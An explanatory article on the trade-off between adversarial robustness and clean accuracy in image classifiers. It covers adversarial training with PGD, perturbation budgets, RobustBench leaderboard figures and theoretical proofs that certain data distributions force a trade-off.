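# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in adversarial machine learning, and the explanations proposed for it

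## Adversarial training and the two kinds of accuracy

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "truck". An attacker who can read a network's weights can usually make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence is to train the network on pictures altered in this way. This works up to a point, but the resulting networks tend to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and they disagree about its cause.

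Christian Szegedy and colleagues named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph dataset ImageNet, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern resembling coloured static, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

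Random noise of that strength has almost no effect. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, note that random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, while a carefully aimed change can be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.1. An attacker who shifts each input by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by about 9.2. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by less than 0.2. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

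### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. So every definition of robustness starts with a set Δ of allowed perturbations. Usually Δ contains every change δ whose size, in some norm, is at most a budget ε. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

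The infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one.

A colour image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers usually divide these by 255. An infinity-norm budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range, raising some and lowering others. For example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

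*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in the infinity norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 in the infinity norm for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different attacks, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Spread evenly, the Euclidean budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per number, but it also allows an attacker to change a single number by 127/255, which the infinity-norm budget forbids.

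The budgets are conventions, which Croce and colleagues say the field chose so that the true label should stay the same. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a plain grey square. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple algorithms detect the altered images almost every time. This is a fair objection to the benchmark as a model of real attacks, but it matters less for the trade-off. If a classifier mislabels an image that people still recognize, the error needs explaining even if a filter could have caught the image.

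### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y, and the average runs over the distribution D that the data come from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

No attacker appears in this formula. For that reason the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, hold that the brittleness of ordinary networks should surprise nobody. Adversarial training puts the attacker in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method on this objective:

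$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that increases the network's loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change. In practice, researchers average over a finite training set because they don't have the whole distribution.

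Here is one training step from their CIFAR-10 recipe, with pixel values on the 0-to-255 scale and a budget of 8. The program draws a batch of labelled images and moves each one to a random starting point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, while the weights stay fixed. The sign of that gradient shows, for every colour value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss. The program shifts each value by 2 in the harmful direction, and pulls back to the edge of the budget any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. In symbols, with step size α = 2 and ε = 8:

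$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big)$$

Seven rounds of this give the perturbation δ*. The procedure is projected gradient ascent on the loss, though the literature mostly calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD. Only now does the program touch the weights. It takes an ordinary gradient step of size η on the altered image, paired with the original label:

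$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The training algorithm then draws the next batch and attacks again, because the network has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. Each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

The weight update treats δ* as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ* is the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because common network components make the loss non-smooth and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. The case for the method is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily during training. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the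 final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist, but attacks that follow gradients seem unlikely to find it.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks against a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, because its single large step takes little computation. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way overfits to the narrow family of perturbations that the step produces, and PGD still fools it.

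### Measuring the two accuracies

Standard accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Leaving an input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than standard accuracy because it depends on the worst of all allowed changes to each image. Computing it exactly is NP-hard (intractable in general, as far as anyone knows), even for networks with a single layer. Researchers usually run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause errors on some of those images. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against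 the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Croce and colleagues reduce this problem with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run on the images that withstood the earlier ones. They also exclude defences such as randomised classifiers and networks with zero gradients, which often hinder the standard attacks without making the network much more robust. The result is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, though the true value may still be lower.

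A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label of a given image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), an image counts towards certified accuracy only if the procedure returns the correct label and a guaranteed radius larger than the budget. That method relies on random sampling, so its guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. An image without a certificate may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that certified accuracy holds against every attacker within the norm limit, whereas testing with attacks covers only the attacks that were run. However, certificates often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

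The strength of the attack used in testing affects how large the trade-off looks. A weak attack inflates robust accuracy but doesn't change standard accuracy, so a defence tested only against weak attacks appears to gain a lot of robustness with little loss of standard accuracy.

### Adversarial training as data augmentation

Early on, there was good reason to expect no trade-off. Data augmentation, a routine practice, adds flipped, shifted or cropped copies of the training images so that the network learns to ignore such differences, and it generally improves accuracy. Adversarial training also adds altered copies with unchanged labels, but it picks the most confusing copy instead of a random one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, which should also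 improve accuracy on clean inputs.

The first results fitted that view. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger network, it cut the error from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs. These are small gains on an easy task, and the first amounts to ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Adversarial training also reduced the share of adversarial examples that were misclassified to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes still misclassified 86% to 90%, about as many as an undefended network.

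In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter showed training curves for harder images in which the adversarially trained network consistently performed worse on clean inputs than the ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and on the full training sets standard accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew.

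Whether adversarial training lowers standard accuracy on MNIST remains in dispute. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found that their adversarially trained network had a lower test error than the one trained normally. They attribute the disagreement with Tsipras and colleagues to a different weight initialisation. On CIFAR-10, they too found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy, from 95.2% to 87.3%.

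### Three claims behind the word "trade-off"

The measured trade-off is the fall in standard accuracy that accompanies a gain in robust accuracy. Authors also use "trade-off" for three claims about why the fall happens. Each claim implies a different remedy, and each could explain part of the loss.

One claim is that the best robust classifier is less accurate than the best ordinary classifier even with unlimited data. If so, the loss comes from the task itself, and better engineering cannot remove it. This happens when the classes are so close together that an attacker can move an example of one class into the region of another. Tsipras and colleagues construct a less obvious case, in which near-perfect accuracy depends on combining many weakly predictive features that a small perturbation can reverse, while the one feature that survives the attack is right only 95% of the time. Zhang and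 Sun (2024) apply the idea to real images in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They argue that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, which is the error that even the best possible classifier cannot avoid, and they calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. This limit applies to robust accuracy, so it does not by itself determine how much standard accuracy a network must lose.

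A second claim, dataset insufficiency, is that a classifier both robust and fully accurate exists, but there is too little data to find it. Raghunathan and colleagues take this position, arguing that such a classifier should exist because imperceptible changes do not normally alter the right answer. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% standard and robust accuracy on its training images, but only 87.3% standard and 45.8% robust accuracy on new ones. On this account, the problem is poor generalisation, and more data should reduce the loss of accuracy.

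The remaining claim is that the data are sufficient but current networks or training objectives are not. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside a whole box around each image, while an ordinary classifier only has to separate the images themselves. The more complicated boundary may need a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD collapsed into giving every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the ordinary task. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that today's networks are large enough, because they reach perfect accuracy on the training set. This reply is only partly convincing, because a network can fit 50,000 training images and their surroundings without being able to represent a function that is also right around every unseen image. Perfect training accuracy also does not rule out a problem with the objective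 or the optimiser, since many different networks could achieve it and training settles on one. If the claim is right, a larger network or a different loss function should recover the lost accuracy from the same data.

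## How much clean accuracy image classifiers lose

Raghunathan and colleagues found that standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. The drop in standard accuracy means that errors on ordinary images rose from about one in 21 to one in 8.

Those figures are from 2019. The best robust networks now lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10, but how much less depends on the ordinary network used for comparison.

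### The budget and the dataset

Tsipras and colleagues show most clearly how the loss of clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget, because they changed only the budget and kept the network and training images fixed. With normal training, their networks scored 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results with adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured at the budget used in training.

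| Dataset and norm | Budget | Standard accuracy | Change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, infinity | 0.1 | 99.36% | +0.05 | 95.05% |
| MNIST, infinity | 0.2 | 98.99% | −0.32 | 92.86% |
| MNIST, infinity | 0.3 | 97.37% | −1.94 | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, infinity | 2/255 | 89.64% | −2.56 | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, infinity | 4/255 | 86.54% | −5.66 | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, infinity | 8/255 | 79.57% | −12.63 | 41.93% |
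| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 20/255 | 91.77% | −0.43 | 84.70% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 80/255 | 88.38% | −3.82 | 68.69% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 320/255 | 75.75% | −16.45 | 39.76% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls slightly faster as the infinity-norm budget grows. Each extra 1/255 lowers it by about 1.3 percentage points at first and by about 1.7 points between 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, even though it is nearly ten times the largest infinity-norm budget for CIFAR-10. The digits are mostly white strokes on black, so a black pixel remains darker than a white one even after a shift of 0.3.

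Some of the MNIST loss may also come from poor training. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, standard accuracy at the 0.3 budget rose by 1.8 points and robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. This fits the finding of Raghunathan and colleagues that a better weight initialisation removes the MNIST loss at equal robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same mixture raised standard accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points, which looks much more like a real trade-off.

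On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, adversarial training causes a large loss of clean accuracy even at small perturbation budgets. An older copy of RobustBench's documentation, hosted by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network) with 76.52% standard accuracy after ordinary training and 64.02% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 34.96% robust accuracy at 4/255. The 12.5-point loss in standard accuracy is more than twice what Tsipras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, though with a different network.

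### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. This 2024 network, a WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, each 16 times the usual width), was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The 2018 network from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. Both accuracies have risen substantially, so a gain in one does not require a fixed loss in the other. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links the recent records to extra training images on CIFAR-10 and to larger networks on ImageNet.

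How much standard accuracy the top robust network loses depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. RobustBench includes one for reference, a smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top robust network scores 1.1 points lower than this one on standard accuracy and makes about 1.2 times as many mistakes. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.50%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Compared with that classifier, the top robust network scores 5.8 points lower and makes more than 12 times as many mistakes.

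Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models that RobustBench listed across four combinations of dataset and budget. The next table gives the average shortfall in standard accuracy, in percentage points. The same-architecture column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | All models, against the same architecture | All models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
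|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, infinity, 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, infinity, 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, infinity, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The perturbation budget alone does not determine how much clean accuracy a classifier loses. The loss is far larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the images are the same size. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten.

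The same-architecture column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, but its averages include networks from 2019 onwards, many of them long surpassed. For the ImageNet architectures available in a standard software library, Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracy from the original training recipe rather than from improved recipes for the same network. The loss therefore looks too small when the robust network was trained with a modern recipe. This may be why one robust ImageNet model appears to be 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

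### When the attack is too weak

MeanSparse, the second entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, adds an operation to a network that has already been through adversarial training. Applied to the top network, it lowered standard accuracy by only 0.08 points and seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. But Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to a defence, and an attack adapted to MeanSparse cut robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same happened to the other MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 and to the one on CIFAR-100. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so still places MeanSparse first.

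Some defences further down RobustBench's list kept almost all their standard accuracy but turned out to have almost no robustness. One of them, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (2020), has 93.79% standard accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy.

Even modest cuts to the evaluation change the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. That difference is enough to reorder neighbouring leaderboard entries but far too small to hide the trade-off.

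### ImageNet-scale and image-text models

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255 and tested on the same 1,000 images:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 196.5 |
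| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 44.5 |

With a 100-step PGD attack alone, the robust accuracies would have been 1.6 to 4.3 points higher. Each standard accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images and has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. CoCa, the best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, reaches 91.0%, about 11 points above Swin-L. CoCa learned from huge collections of images and captions, so the difference reflects much more than robustness.

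Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with written descriptions, so they can classify a picture by choosing the best-matching class name. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts such a model with 16 training images per class and a training budget of 1/255. On OxfordPets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, it reached 68.93% robust accuracy at a test budget of 4/255. This is high for so little training, but the test used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and telling pet breeds apart is a much narrower task than classifying ImageNet images. The figure also doesn't show how much standard accuracy was lost, because that requires the same model's standard accuracy before and after robust training.

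### What comparisons between models can show

In the ImageNet table above, the networks with higher robust accuracy also have higher standard accuracy. This doesn't show that robustness improves accuracy, because the two strongest networks have more than four times as many parameters as the ResNet-101, which also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation. A leaderboard shows which combinations of standard and robust accuracy somebody has achieved. To measure how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust, one needs to compare two networks that differ only in whether they were trained against an attacker.

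No published comparison shows how much clean accuracy the best current robust CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-94-16, loses through adversarial training. Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for the same network trained ordinarily, let alone on the same 300 million synthetic images. The 1.1-point loss against RobustBench's reference is probably too low, since an ordinary network with that much size and data should beat the reference's 94.78%. The 5.8-point loss against the best ordinary classifier may be too high, because that classifier differs in more than its lack of adversarial training.

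Networks trained with ordinary amounts of compute have also improved much less than the record results suggest. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 using a single graphics card. It reached 85.04% standard accuracy and 43.60% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, both slightly below what Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

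The accuracy loss also depends on how the network is trained. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images close to the decision boundary, meaning those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Limiting the perturbations of these images to that tenth raised standard accuracy and hardly changed robustness, while weakening the perturbations of the other images sharply reduced robustness. So at least part of the usual accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 can be avoided with little change in robustness. The experiment used a small network, a ResNet-18, and it is not yet known how much the change would help the largest ones.

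### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Another way to shrink the measured loss is to run two networks and combine their answers. In the simplest version, the system takes a weighted average of the probabilities from a robust network and a standard one:

$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{robust}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{standard}}(x)$$

Suppose α, the weight on the robust network, is 0.75 and the input is an unaltered picture of a dog. The robust network assigns 45% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", while the standard network assigns 1% to "cat" and 98% to "dog". The weighted average is 34% for "cat" and 54.5% for "dog", so including the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake.

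When an attacker alters the picture, the standard network can at worst put all its probability on one wrong class. If the right class still leads every other class by a margin m in the robust network, it leads in the average by at least αm − (1 − α). This lead is positive whenever m exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is one third in this example. The mixture therefore keeps the right answer on images where the robust network is confident even under attack, and relies on the standard network's prediction elsewhere.

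The leading mixtures, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, are more elaborate. MixedNUTS combines the two networks nonlinearly, and adaptive smoothing adds a third network to control the mixing. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, MixedNUTS has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, and adaptive smoothing has 95.23% and 68.06%. Both have higher standard accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinary reference network. Their standard accuracy is also about 1.5 points higher than that of the best single robust network, but their robust accuracy is 4.0 and 5.7 points lower, respectively.

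The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where the best single network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% and 41.80%, so it gains 7.9 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing reaches 85.21% and 38.72%.

The way robust accuracy is scored helps explain why a mixture can gain clean accuracy while losing little robust accuracy. The single CIFAR-100 network already fails on 57% of the test images under attack. Those images count as failures even if the system classifies their unaltered versions correctly, so a mixture can rely on the standard network for them without lowering its robust score. On CIFAR-10, the best single network fails on only 26% under attack and already classifies nearly 94% of unaltered images correctly, so a mixture has less to gain.

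Mixtures can therefore have higher standard accuracy than today's single robust networks at nearly the same robust accuracy, but an attacker can still overturn most of the additional correct answers. They also remain less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers. Adaptive smoothing reaches 95.23% on CIFAR-10, 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier, and Bunzel found no smaller gap among the 98 models at that budget.

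## Proofs that the data distribution can force a trade-off

The records on CIFAR-10 keep improving, so at least part of the lost accuracy can be recovered, but it is not yet known whether all of it can. For some artificial data distributions, a loss is provably unavoidable. Even with unlimited data and a free choice of classifier, the most robust classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the most accurate one. How much these proofs matter for photographs depends on whether photographs share the properties that the proofs rely on.

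### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known example comes from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature, x₁, agrees with the label with probability p. Each of the d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, η or −η, with the same sign as the label. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε (an infinity-norm budget).

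With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, a single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that predicts the label from this sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

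Now the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 away from the label. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and the same classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

The damage depends heavily on the attack budget ε. With ε = 0.01, the attacked average would still have mean 0.02y, and the averaging classifier would have about 97.7% robust accuracy. The damage becomes serious when ε is comparable to η, which is much smaller than the strong feature.

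### Why no cleverer classifier escapes

One might hope to combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this fails. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the cap on robust accuracy is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the cap is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this cap, so the bound is tight at that point.

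The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Afterwards the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have had under the opposite label. For any classifier, define two probabilities, averaged over the two labels:

- A is the probability that it answers against both kinds of feature when the strong feature and the weak features indicate the same label.
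- B is the probability that it follows the strong feature when the two kinds indicate different labels.

Without an attack, the weak features come from the distribution for the true label. With probability p the strong feature indicates the true label too, and the classifier errs with probability A. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs by following it, with probability B. So

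$$\text{standard error} = pA + (1-p)B \le \delta$$

Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is right, and the classifier is correct only if it follows that feature. With probability 1 − p everything indicates the wrong label, and the classifier is correct only if it answers against both:

$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = pB + (1-p)A$$

Multiplying the first inequality by p/(1 − p) gives

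$$\frac{p^2}{1-p}A + pB \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the accuracy under this attack, which gives the cap. A worst-case attacker lowers accuracy at least as much, so the cap also holds for robust accuracy.

The argument holds for classifiers of any size and for any amount of training data. The attack also doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same altered inputs fool every highly accurate classifier. This may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

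The choice of training method still matters. Tsipras and colleagues consider a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data, with η slightly larger than in the example above. Ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, and standard and robust accuracy are then both p.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also looks for this pattern in real data, using linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness. These results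 match the theoretical model's prediction, though the task is far simpler than recognising photographs.

### Natural error and boundary error

In this model, the accurate classifier fails because almost every input lies within the attacker's reach of its decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turn that observation into an accounting identity and then into a training method. They split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

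$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% standard and 45.8% robust accuracy has a natural error of 12.7%. Its boundary error is at least 41.5%, and could be higher because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images.

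The identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't prove that reducing one part must increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two parts do trade off. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between the two labels. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, which is the best possible.

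Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second penalises the network f when its output changes under attack, whether or not the original output was right. Standard adversarial training instead compares the output on the attacked input with the label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms, and varying it traces out a curve. The table shows part of that curve for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a small network on MNIST at 0.1.

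| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust (PGD) | MNIST standard | MNIST robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight gains steadily less robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy lost. The gain is 6.4 points when the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but less than half a point when it rises from 3 to 5.

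Such a curve describes only one method and one network. The current leader on RobustBench has both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy than every point on the curve. Finding the limit that the data themselves impose requires knowing the data distribution exactly.

### Exact curves for Gaussian data

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out that limit for two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A share π of the examples belongs to the class at μ, and the attacker can move each example by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, which is smaller than the length of μ.

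Only an input's position t along the line through the two centres matters. The best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier both choose the class at μ when t exceeds a threshold, but the thresholds differ:

$$t_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{q}{2\|\mu\|} \qquad\quad t_{\text{robust}} = \frac{q}{2(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)} \qquad\quad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Dobriban and colleagues start their proof from the known fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary expands by ε. They use this to show that for any classifier, some flat boundary does at least as well on both standard and robust accuracy. The best attack on a flat boundary pushes each Gaussian cloud towards the other by ε, so the robust problem is the ordinary problem with the centres closer together.

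If the two classes are equally common, q is zero and both thresholds are zero. One classifier is then best on both measures, and there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the robust threshold moves further into its territory. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with centres at distance 1 from the origin, a rare class making up 20% of the data and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give these accuracies:

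| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Best robust | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always picks the common class | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |

The best robust classifier loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Standard accuracy falls only on the rare class and rises on the common class. At this budget, the best robust classifier is barely better than one that ignores its input.

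CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so simple imbalance of this kind doesn't explain the loss there. But a trade-off can arise even when the classes are nearly equal in size. Dobriban and colleagues also place three clouds in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The best ordinary classifier assigns an interval to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust.

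The trade-off also depends on the attacker's norm. Against an infinity-norm attacker, the best robust linear classifier reduces the mean of each feature by ε and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. The dropped features are the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, which the best ordinary classifier would use, so a trade-off can occur even with equal classes.

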